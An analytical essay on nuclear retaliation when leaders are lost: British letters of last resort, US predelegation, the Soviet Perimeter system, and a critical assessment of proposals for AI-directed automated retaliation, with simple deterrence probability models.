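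The instruction is usually said to be one of four: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the boat under American or Australian command if that is still possible. The UK Defence Journal takes its list from a 2008 BBC radio documentary. Pollock's *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* quotes an older list from a 2002 book review, which contains no instruction to hold fire. All of this is second-hand. Nobody reads the old letters, so there is no record of what prime ministers have chosen.

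A prime minister may order no retaliation because deterrence will already have failed by the time anyone opens the letter, and may see no purpose in killing millions of people afterwards. Such an order does little to weaken deterrence as long as the letter stays secret, because an attacker cannot count on being spared.

The commander may open the safe only if the crew concludes that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* mentions a fixed waiting period, rumoured to be a few days. The most famous test, also given by Pollock's source, is whether the BBC's morning radio news programme, *Today*, is still on the air. The real procedure is secret and presumably longer. A broken transmitter could silence one programme, but it would not silence the navy's own broadcasts and foreign stations, and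 somebody would probably repair it within several days. The wait therefore protects against a false trigger, and a commander whose boat is well hidden has time to wait.

A British crew can act on the letters without a code from London, because it can fire its missiles with what is already on board. An American crew that heard nothing could not fire, because it would lack the unlock codes. The drawback of the British system is weaker negative control, meaning weaker safeguards against unauthorized launch. No lock would stop a crew that agreed to fire without orders, so Britain relies on the crew's discipline and on the number of people who would have to take part.

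Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a post on a British defence blog, describes the letters as far less important than their almost mythical reputation suggests. They do apply only when every other means of command has failed, but people propose automated retaliation for exactly that situation. Britain relies instead on a written letter and an officer who has to decide whether the time has come to read it.

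### Eisenhower's advance authority

In the 1950s the United States dealt with the same problem by giving generals and admirals authority to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) sets out the sequence from declassified papers. In late 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved wider guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers.

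The early guidelines covered attacks that left no time to consult the president and attacks that prevented him from making a decision. The conditions for all-out retaliation were strict on paper. Under the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the head of the Strategic Air Command could order it only if he could not reach the Joint Chiefs and had confirmation, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred. Burr (2001) adds that this authority ended once it was possible to communicate with the president or a successor.

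Other papers show attempts to keep the response limited and reversible. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a February 1957 draft from The President and the Bomb, restricted commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, which is impossible with ballistic missiles.

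The rules were looser for attacks on American forces overseas. Burr points out that they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower was uneasy about delegating the authority to use nuclear weapons. In June 1958 he remarked that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He repeatedly had the wording of the instructions tightened so that no officer would assume the authority because of an accident or bad information. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak and feared that allies would then restrict nuclear use from their territory or expel American forces. Eisenhower's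 answer was to show them to only six or seven commanders, each of whom would certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

Kennedy left the instructions in force, and they were in effect during the Cuban missile crisis. His adviser McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. In January 1963 McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide. Yet in 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions. He seems to have disliked the arrangement but to have had no better plan in case the president died.

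By 1968 these instructions had the code name Furtherance, and Johnson's advisers had found a worse problem in them. If the president was killed or missing during an attack, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. As Burr explains in his 2012 account, they did so even if only one country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. That October, Johnson changed the orders to allow a limited response against the country that attacked and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him, "This was dangerous." The earlier orders involved people at every step, but officers are a safeguard only if they have room to judge what has happened. These orders left them so little to decide that the outcome could have been much the same as with a machine.

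Blair reports that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan kept predelegation in some form, and that senior commanders passed the authority further down, generally to two-star generals and admirals. One former deputy head of the Strategic Air Command told him that he could have ordered an all-out attack. According to Blair, President Bill Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, ended the practice in about 1993. Senior generals told Blair this, and Perry confirmed it. Clinton and Perry did not collect the launch codes that the military had distributed. When the Eisenhower papers came out in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited sources who believed that some elements of predelegation still existed. Blair's account is stronger because it has a named witness, but the government has never publicly settled the matter.

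Eisenhower approved his instructions in 1959, before the first American missile submarine went on patrol in late 1960. They were written for a force that consisted mostly of bombers, which would be destroyed on their runways if nobody ordered them to take off. Submarines removed most of the urgency, since a hidden boat loses nothing by waiting. But they did not help a commander who could not reach anyone in authority, so that part of Eisenhower's reasoning still applies.

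### What waiting can repair, and what it cannot

The value of time can be put in a simple model. Suppose that after an attack there is a fixed chance q, each day, that some legitimate successor reaches a working transmitter and gets an order through to at least one submarine. If the days are independent, the chance of success within n days is

P(order arrives within n days) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a launch order has a 20% chance of getting through each day, the chance that one has arrived rises to 49% after three days and 89% after ten. A missile in a silo that is about to be hit can't wait that long. Because a submarine can, slow measures such as driving a cabinet minister to a bunker, repairing an antenna or moving an aircraft to another airfield can do what a fast trigger is meant to do.

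Delay need not weaken retaliation. Blair and colleagues propose aiming a purely retaliatory force at government facilities, refineries, power plants and similar targets, and they note that destroying these is not urgent. Such targets do not move, so a later strike can still hit them. A strike on the enemy's remaining missiles must be quick, because they may soon be gone, but a state can deter without threatening them.

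Blair's work is also the best reason to doubt the model. In the 1980s, he and the political scientist John Steinbruner argued that command was the weakest part of the American deterrent. Steinbruner made the case in his article *Nuclear Decapitation*, and Blair set it out at greater length in 1985. In Blair's account, a few dozen warheads on the right command posts and communication sites could have crippled the system. The only post with a decent chance of surviving was the original Looking Glass aircraft, which Strategic Air Command kept in the air day and night with a general on board. But its most reliable radios had a short range, and studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would burn out its electronics, so the pilot might be unable to steer within minutes.

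Some of this is out of date. The military has since protected the electronics of its command aircraft against such pulses. But Blair took account of that when he estimated in 2020 that the network would collapse within hours at most, and he did not expect it to recover. If he is right, the model needs another term. Let c be the chance that the attack destroys every means of sending an order for good. Then

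P(order arrives within n days) = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

If c is 50%, the chance is 45% after ten days and never rises above 50%, however long the wait. More time may allow a successor to be found or a damaged radio to be repaired, but it doesn't help if every transmitter that reaches the submarines is lost.

Nobody outside the government can calculate c. Blair had served in the system and interviewed many of the people who ran it. The record of predelegation also supports him, since presidents would hardly have accepted its risks for 30 years if they had trusted their communications. But his standard was demanding. The war games he describes involved a series of strikes, pauses for negotiation and fresh orders over two simulated days. An attacker could prevent that sort of control with far less damage than it would take to stop one short message from reaching one submarine. To feel safe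 from retaliation, the attacker would have to be confident of stopping that message. Steinbruner and Blair make a strong case that the United States could not have managed a nuclear war, but a weaker one that it could not have retaliated at all, though Blair reports that many insiders feared it couldn't.

The aircraft also limit how long an American order can wait. An E-4B can fly for about 12 hours without refuelling and 72 hours with it, but the tankers that refuel it need surviving bases. Looking Glass stopped its continuous flights in 1990, so a surprise attack might catch the present aircraft on the ground. A submarine makes its own air and fresh water and can stay out until food runs low. Its weapons may therefore remain usable for weeks after the last aircraft able to send it an order has landed. If the 20% daily chance in the example depended entirely on aircraft that lasted three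 days, the total chance would stop rising at 49%, and q would probably fall sooner as crews tired and the enemy kept attacking. New missiles and cyberattacks may make these links even more fragile.

Blair and his colleagues conclude that the American nuclear budget should put the command network ahead of any new weapon. They call this "an immense but surmountable challenge", and do not propose to hand the decision to a machine. One practical reason to agree with them is that an automated system on land would also have to reach the submarines by radio. If its transmitter survived the attack, a successor could use it too, given a few days to get there. Without a surviving transmitter, neither could send the order. The automated system would have a clear advantage only if the transmitter survived and no one entitled to use it did. A state can prepare for that case by naming more successors in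 more places, or by leaving sealed orders on the submarines, as Britain does.

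## How automated retaliation systems work

The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with its Perimeter system, which entered service in about 1985. Perimeter connected explosion sensors, a bunker crew and rockets carrying radio transmitters, so that a launch order could still reach the missiles if nobody in Moscow was left to send one. Britain relies instead on a letter of instructions that an officer would read if the country's leaders were lost.

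Almost everything outsiders know about Perimeter comes from a few people, so accounts that agree may share a source. The main source for Thompson (2009), *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, is Valery Yarynich, a colonel who spent 30 years in the Soviet missile forces and General Staff and helped build the system. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, likewise relies on a book by Yarynich. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed some of the details.

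### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet strategic weapons could not physically carry out a launch order. Podvig explains that the leadership first had to issue a preliminary command to open the channels for transmitting one. This command launched nothing by itself, so leaders could issue it in response to an alarm they did not fully trust. Issuing it probably took more than one leader, and Podvig is almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. In the Russian system, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal, and at least two of them must send a code (Ryabikhin, 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*).

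The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch on its own if certain conditions held. In Blair's account, the General Staff activates a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Thompson says only that a high official would switch the system on in a crisis. In all these accounts, people in authority had to activate Perimeter before it could do anything.

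Once active, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. Blair places the radio station in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The ground shock from an explosion in the city would reach the bunker in roughly ten seconds and the pressure wave in about three minutes, so the system could confirm the explosion quickly.

After detecting an explosion, the system checked whether any link to the General Staff's war room still worked. Thompson reports that if one did, and if between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, since someone was presumably alive to order a counterattack. If every link was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker, who might have been a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. Losing the links was only indirect evidence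 that the leadership was dead, because broken cables would look the same from the bunker. Podvig describes a slightly stricter condition, in which the post had to establish the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. How it would have distinguished those losses from a communications failure is not public.

According to Blair, a buried low-frequency antenna then sends the order to command rockets in silos or on trucks up to 600 miles away. These rockets launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the signal to fire. The signal bypasses the intermediate headquarters, and the missiles can launch without any action by their local crews.

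American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984. The station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test range. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. The two launches came 40 minutes apart. The test showed that the radio relay and remote firing worked, but no exercise could show what the officers in the bunker would do after a real attack.

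The United States had most of the same parts, including command rockets and sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. According to Thompson, it never combined them into one system because it feared an accident, and relied instead on the officers aboard its Looking Glass aircraft.

### Does a person take the last step?

Blair's 1993 account comes closest to describing a true doomsday machine. A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automatic. Yarynich insisted that the people in the bunker had a choice. He told Thompson that if there were explosions and all communications were broken, they "can" launch, stressing the word "can". He also said that Soviet designers had produced several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had rejected all of them. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, puts the bunker crew at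 three officers.

Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, denies that Perimeter has any automatic response and describes it as a communication system that uses rockets to carry launch orders. His best evidence is a 1985 Soviet document in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had been neglected. Under the proposal, the leadership would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary that it was on. Belyakov is unlikely to have complained if Perimeter, which was then entering service, had already been such a system. Podvig (2025) adds that the idea never had enough support among the leadership and that the Soviet command system never operated that way.

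Part of the dispute comes from confusing two crews. When Blair writes that missiles would fire without human participation, he means participation by the men at the silos and on the launch trucks, while Yarynich was talking about the officers in the bunker. Podvig accepts that individual missiles could fire without their local crews, so the accounts are compatible on this point. They still differ on whether the bunker officers would judge the situation or merely complete a procedure, and Podvig concedes that no outsider knows how much freedom those officers had.

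A crew that can refuse to turn a key provides some protection, even if its instructions are to turn it, but Thompson rightly doubts that it provides much. The officer would be cut off underground, with a checklist in front of him and evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country. Yarynich could not say whether he would have pressed the button himself. "Semi-automatic" is still the best description of Perimeter on the available evidence, and Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous.

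Less is known about the system today. Ryabikhin reports that General Sergei Karakayev, the head of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded the same forces in the 1990s, said the system was working and had been improved. Both men had an interest in making Russian retaliation look certain, but they were in a position to know. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim, labeled unconfirmed, that the system now depends on artificial intelligence software. There is no public evidence to check this claim against.

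### Why a state with submarines built it

The Soviet Union had dozens of missile submarines when it built Perimeter, but most of its long-range warheads were on land, and its submarines were easier to track than American ones. Perimeter seems to have served mainly the land-based missiles. Ryabikhin writes that the command rockets would also relay the order to submarines, but a submerged boat would need an antenna near the surface to receive it, because a rocket can't carry the enormous aerial needed to transmit at the very low frequencies that reach deeper. Blair mentions separate command posts deep under the Urals, with hardened antennas for sending orders to submarines.

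Soviet planners expected enough of their land-based missiles to survive an attack to retaliate. Podvig recounts that in the late 1960s, a government commission set up to settle a dispute over strategy between rival missile designers recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and the Soviet Union did not need many missiles to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But the surviving forces had to receive an order to fire, which an American attack on Moscow could prevent.

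Perimeter complemented a survivable force, because its command rockets would have had nothing to launch if no missiles had outlasted the first strike. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that survivable weapons make such systems unnecessary. It is much weaker evidence for automating the decision to retaliate, because Perimeter mostly added a durable transmitter and a bunker crew with permission to use it.

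Predelegation was also not a good alternative in the Soviet Union, because officers there could not fire weapons that were physically locked until the preliminary command arrived. Blair compares Perimeter with American predelegation, which applied in much the same circumstances but used less machinery and spread launch authority among more people. Soviet leaders preferred to keep that authority in very few places, with technical checks on when it could be used.

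Fear of an American attack made the investment seem worthwhile. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that virtually all the officials interviewed had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Thompson emphasises the Pershing II missiles that the United States placed in West Germany in December 1983, which Soviet planners thought would leave them only 10 to 15 minutes after radar detection. But Blair dates the invention of Perimeter to the 1970s, and its full test took place less than a year after the Pershings arrived, so the missiles may have added urgency but were not the original reason for the system.

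### Did it make leaders more willing to wait?

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's real purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership. If radar showed an ambiguous signal, the leaders could switch the system on and wait. Nothing would happen if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, but retaliation would follow an actual attack even if the leaders were dead.

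The reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose a leader thinks an alarm is real with probability p, and that r is the chance of still being able to retaliate after waiting for explosions. Firing at once makes retaliation certain in this example, but it starts a nuclear war if the alarm is false. Waiting carries a risk of p × (1 − r) that a real attack goes unanswered, while firing carries a risk of 1 − p that there was no attack. If the leader considers these outcomes equally bad, firing at once is the better choice only when

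p > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 20%, the leader should fire when more than about 56% sure that the attack is real. If r is 90%, the threshold rises to about 91%. A sensible leader would consider starting a war by mistake far worse than leaving an attack unanswered, which raises both thresholds. A higher r still makes waiting more attractive. Perimeter could raise r, but a hidden submarine that could reliably receive orders would also raise it, without automating the decision.

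There is better historical evidence for the logic behind Perimeter than for the claim that it changed anyone's behaviour. The Soviet Union had considered and rejected launch on warning more than a decade before Perimeter entered service. Soviet radars detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision, and the satellites added later did not help much. Perimeter therefore made an existing policy of waiting more workable. In the early 1980s the military was also preparing to fire sooner, after the first explosions but while the attack was still under way. This plan still required proof of an attack, but it shows that even with Perimeter, the military still wanted to use its silo missiles before the enemy destroyed them.

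The system's secrecy fits the idea that it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who were almost the only people who knew about it. But the military may have kept it secret because it feared that the United States would find a way to disable it, a fear Thompson also reports. Yarynich himself later called the secrecy "utter stupidity" because a hidden system could not deter the enemy, according to a column on him in West Hawaii Today (2012).

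Perimeter did not lead Russia to rule out launch on warning. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Dvorkin (2015), a former official in the missile forces, saw no reason to believe that current strategies had discarded launch on warning. Podvig thinks that Russia may have written the option into its doctrine to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed because the geography has not. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest scenario and notes that Moscow never explicitly committed itself to waiting. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, but there is no public record of a crisis in which they switched it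 on and waited because of it.

### The American proposal

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own dead hand. They were concerned about what they call attack-time compression, in which new weapons leave less and less time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance, and that an AI system detect the attack, match it to one of those responses and direct the retaliation.

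Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin acknowledged in 2019 that AI had failed in many ways and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through repeated practice, the way a program learns Go. Michael Horowitz raised a related objection, telling the journalist Matt Field that developers would have to train warning algorithms entirely on simulated attacks.

Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* was more insistent and detailed. A newly elected president would meet advisers in peacetime, consider a range of possible first strikes and choose a response to each. Technicians would load these choices into a system with two modes. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response closest to the earlier choice, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find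 the closest response and authorise it. A president in a crisis could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the change.

Lowther and McGiffin write that their proposed system would not give decision-making authority to artificial intelligence, because the president would have made the choices already. But the president would have chosen only the response to each scenario. In automatic mode, the machine would decide whether an attack is really happening and which scenario it resembles, so this would be automated retaliation in the full sense. The proposal resembles the system Belyakov wanted more than it resembles Perimeter because, like Belyakov's system, it would have the leadership switch on an automatic response in a crisis and then announce it. The Soviet high command declined to build something like this when it had the chance.

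Automated retaliation systems would guard against error mainly by requiring several algorithms of different designs to agree. Each would assess the same data, and the result would move forward only if the algorithms were unanimous. Otherwise, a human would have to step in. Suppose there are three algorithms, and each mistakes a harmless signal for an attack once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. But the rate could be close to one in 100 if all three read the same misleading infrared image.

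Requiring agreement also makes the system less likely to retaliate automatically when an attack is real. If each algorithm recognises a real attack 95% of the time, again independently, all three will agree in only about 86% of real attacks. In the other 14%, the system would wait for a person, which uses up the minutes it was supposed to save. If the president is already dead, the country is in roughly the same position as it would be without a dead hand. A designer could let two algorithms outvote the third, but that would reduce the protection against false triggers.

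### The option of a stronger second strike

The 2019 article also listed ways to avoid the problem without a dead hand. One was a "much more robust second-strike capability", which would let the United States absorb a surprise attack before choosing a response. Lowther and McGiffin granted that this could deter an attack, but worried that the country would have to accept many American deaths in the first strike, the possible loss of its leaders, and damage to its arsenal and command network. They also thought it would have to change its modernisation plans radically, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, when the existing plan was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

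An automated retaliation system, or "dead hand", would not prevent the deaths from an enemy's first strike, so those deaths are a weak objection to relying on a second strike. Once the enemy has fired, a prompt American launch might destroy missiles held in reserve, but it cannot stop the warheads already launched. Field reports the remark that a second strike means there has already been a first strike somewhere, but this is also true of a reply launched while the enemy's missiles are in the air. Only better deterrence beforehand would save those lives, and the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack also provides that deterrence.

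The cost objection does not account for the submarines the United States already has. Lowther and McGiffin discuss mobile missiles as though a survivable force would have to be built largely from scratch, and they do not consider what the American submarines at sea contribute. Horowitz, replying to Field, starts from those existing forces and argues that a state with a secure second strike can probably absorb some variation in the speed of attack, because it will always be able to retaliate. He assumes that the order to retaliate gets through, so the loss of leaders and damage to the command network remain better objections than cost.

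### Firing before impact and firing after detonation

Perimeter acts only after nuclear weapons have exploded and contact with the leadership has failed. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose could fire when it detected incoming weapons, before any had landed. They wrote in 2019 that their system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch" because it would act on its own assessment of the inbound threat.

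A nuclear force that can survive an attack does not need an automatic response before impact. Launching early can save missiles in silos from being destroyed, but a submarine at sea gains nothing from it because it can fire just as well an hour later. If the only fear is that the president will be killed, an automated system for submarines can wait until it detects nuclear explosions before triggering retaliation.

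A better argument for the early trigger applies only if no transmitter can be built to survive the first strike. The order may then have to go out before impact, and the submarines would have to receive it on the first attempts. The Soviet Union put transmitters on rockets in hardened silos, and the United States puts them on aircraft. Either method allows the system, or a surviving successor, to wait for proof of an attack.

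The early trigger is also poorly suited to some of the weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin most. They warn that stealthy cruise missiles can avoid radar by flying low and taking indirect routes. A system that fires when it detects incoming weapons cannot respond to those it misses. AI may improve detection, as they hope, but if it doesn't, the first firm evidence of an attack will be an explosion, which a trigger like Perimeter's would detect.

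A false radar track, or a sunlit cloud that confuses a satellite, could set off a system that responds to warning data. Neither can set off seismic, radiation and pressure sensors, so a system that waits for an explosion avoids these errors, though it can still make others. The system in the American proposal could also wait for confirmed explosions before carrying out its preselected responses, but it would then do little to save the silo missiles, and it was proposed in order to save time.

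### What the machinery replaces

The designs strengthen different parts of the retaliation chain.

| | Perimeter | Proposal in manual mode | Proposal in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving weapons | No change | May save some silo missiles if the president decides sooner | May save more silo missiles; no change for submarines |
| Decision | Covers the loss of the leadership, if the bunker crew goes ahead | Helps a living president; no help if the president is dead | Covers a dead or unreachable president, if the algorithms agree |
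| Order | Adds command rockets as a separate route | May be faster, but over the usual kind of network | The same |
| Execution | Missiles can fire without local crews, according to Blair | Crews still fire | Crews apparently still fire |
| Still relies on | Explosion sensors, communication checks, the bunker crew and the rockets | Warning satellites and radars, the president, transmitters and crews | Warning satellites and radars, transmitters, crews, and a human if the algorithms disagree |

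Perimeter has people between the evidence of an attack and the launch order, but may have none at the missiles. In automatic mode, the American system would have no one deciding whether to send the order, though crews in silos and submarines would presumably still carry it out. Those crews would provide little protection against a mistake, because an order the machine sent in error would carry the correct codes.

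Perimeter does more to deliver the launch order than the American proposal would, because its rockets can transmit the order even if ground lines and headquarters are lost. Lowther and McGiffin want their system to ensure that American forces receive the president's orders, but they describe no new transmitter, so a submarine would still depend on the existing shore stations, satellites and aircraft.

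Neither design guarantees retaliation after a surprise attack, because leaders have to switch the system on first. If a system works 95% of the time once active, but leaders have already activated it in only 60% of the cases where they need it, it will work in at most 57% of those cases. A president could leave the automatic mode on permanently, but it would then be exposed to every sensor fault in peacetime as well as in a crisis. A submarine on routine patrol is already at sea, whether or not anyone predicts an attack.

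## How much automation adds to the credibility of retaliation

An attacker planning a first strike may doubt that the victim will be able to retaliate, and may also doubt that the victim would want to. Submarines at sea answer most of the first doubt, provided that an order can reach them. They do nothing about the second, because a government with all its weapons intact could still decide to leave the attack unanswered. If K is the chance that the victim can retaliate and W is the chance that it would choose to, the chance of retaliation is

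R = K × W

Suppose K is 95% and the attacker thinks the victim is equally likely to retaliate or hold fire, so W is 50% and R is 47.5%. Automation could raise W to nearly 100% and R to nearly 95%, because nobody would have to decide whether to retaliate after the attack. This large increase matters only if it deters someone who would otherwise have attacked.

It is reasonable to doubt that a leader would retaliate, since retaliation cannot undo the attack and might bring more strikes on the survivors. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said in a BBC documentary that he would not have retaliated if the decision had fallen to him (Arms Control Wonk, *Trident on the Radio*, 2008). It might well have, since the New Statesman describes him as one of Prime Minister Harold Wilson's alternate decision-makers. He also said that someone in that position had to make others think the weapons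 would be used.

Psychology gives some reason to expect the opposite. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* (2017) argues that people strike back because revenge is satisfying, whether or not they gain anything from it, and that everyone knows others feel this way too. A second strike is therefore believable even if it would serve no rational purpose. The article distinguishes revenge from measured, calculating tit-for-tat, and traces retaliatory aggression back to the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. A cabinet minister in a bunker, two days after an attack and with advisers in the room, would be deciding in very different conditions. But an attacker would have to bet that the person in charge was like Healey rather than someone who wanted revenge, and Healey made his remarks long after he had left office.

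### Commitments that remove the choice

A threat that someone would rather not carry out is more believable if they can no longer avoid carrying it out. Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains this with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, so she does not believe his refusals. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

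A leader who switches on an automated retaliation system gives up the choice of whether to retaliate. Nobody can then call off the response because it is too late to save anyone. Schelling thinks that saying one "may" retaliate is usually a weak threat, because the speaker admits to having kept the power to decide.

In the house sale, the seller could undo the commitment by finding the person who took the bet and paying them a small sum to cancel it. An automated system that its owner can switch off has the same flaw, because an opponent can demand during a crisis that the owner switch it off. If the owner cannot switch it off, the commitment is stronger, but nobody can correct a mistake.

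In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took this reasoning to its limit in a passage that Air Force Magazine later reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device costing about $10 billion, buried thousands of feet underground and connected to sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would destroy all human life. Leaving aside coding errors, it seemed to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack, because the attacker could not expect to escape.

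Kahn rejected the Doomsday Machine because a failure would kill too many people and give no one a chance to intervene. He was at first wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel drew up a requirement for it, but he found that nearly everyone thought it unacceptable. According to a Hudson Institute account, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does well on the first four criteria and badly on the last two. Automated retaliation with ordinary nuclear weapons is closer to what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, in which a failure of deterrence automatically makes each side destroy the other. He thought the Homicide Pact Machine had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form.

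Kahn also considered a computer that would punish the Soviet Union for breaking any of a long list of rules. He expected the Soviets to hurry to build their own. The first rule on each side would probably forbid the other side's machine, so neither side could keep its machine without breaking the other's rules. Systems that respond only to a nuclear attack can coexist, because each side can satisfy the other's condition by not attacking.

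Much of this theory deals with threats that people have good reason to doubt. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat to defend one's own country is usually believable without special effort, while a threat to fight for another country generally has to be made believable. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had first calculated whether this was the right policy. But Frenchmen did doubt whether American missiles would hit Russia if Russia attacked France. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on one's own country is therefore the threat that least needs a device to make it convincing.

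### How likely retaliation has to be

Let B be the attacker's expected gain from a first strike, C the cost of retaliation if it comes, and R the attacker's own estimate of the chance that it will come. If the attacker gets B either way, it is deterred when

R × C > B

or, put another way, when R is greater than B/C. If retaliation would cost a hundred times as much as the attack could gain, a chance just above 1% is enough. Raising R from 90% to 95% then raises the expected cost from 90 times the gain to 95 times. The attack was already a terrible idea, so the decision does not change.

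| Cost of retaliation compared with the gain | Chance of retaliation needed to deter | Does raising R from 47.5% to 95% matter? | Does raising R from 90% to 95% matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | Over 1% | No | No |
| 10 times | Over 10% | No | No |
| Twice | Over 50% | Yes | No |
| 8% more | Over about 93% | Yes | Yes |

The last five percentage points of probability matter only if the damage from retaliation would exceed the attacker's gain by about 5% to 11%. It is hard to think of a nuclear war that would fall within that range.

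In the same model, a survivable force can deter an attacker who strongly doubts the victim's will to retaliate. If K is 95% and the attacker's loss from retaliation would be a hundred times its gain, an attack looks worthwhile only when W falls to about 1%, meaning the attacker is about 99% sure that the victim's surviving leaders would do nothing. Healey's remarks are a good reason to put W below 100%, but they don't justify putting it that low.

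Schelling's work supports the idea that a small chance of war can deter. In one example, a threat carries a 5% risk of all-out war, so the threatener would probably avoid war even if the threat failed. He also imagines a black box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. He was writing mainly about lesser forms of aggression, where a threat of certain war would be hard to believe. But if a 5% risk can deter a limited move, a much higher risk should deter an all-out attack, unless the attacker expects to gain far more from it.

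*‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* correctly argues that nuclear deterrence becomes "less than airtight" if there is any doubt that retaliation will be automatic, dependable and irreversible. But deterrence does not have to be airtight when an attacker could lose so much more than it could gain.

### Attackers who misjudge, expect little or think war is coming

The attacker's estimate of R may be wrong. Suppose a leader's staff promise a first strike that leaves only a 0.1% chance of retaliation. In the example with a hundredfold cost, that is low enough for the leader to attack. But if the leader allows a 2% chance that the staff have made a serious mistake, and that the true figure would then be 90%, the overall chance is

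0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 90% ≈ 1.9%

which is enough to deter. An overconfident leader might not allow for the mistake. Automation would not help if the staff's mistake was to think that they could find every submarine, but it might if the attacker had underestimated the victim's resolve and believed the announcement that a machine was now in charge.

The attacker may also expect a weak response. The victim might fire only a few warheads at military bases, hoping to save its remaining cities, or the attacker might trust its missile defences to stop most of what arrives. If either belief lowered C to twice the gain, the attacker would be deterred only if it saw more than a 50% chance of retaliation, and automation could raise the chance above that level. Automation could also raise C by fixing a large response in advance, but the response would then be rigid. President Johnson's advisers found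 the same fault in the American orders that applied if an attack killed or cut off the president. A state can also raise C by making more of its warheads survivable, which lets it wait until it knows the facts before deciding how large the response should be.

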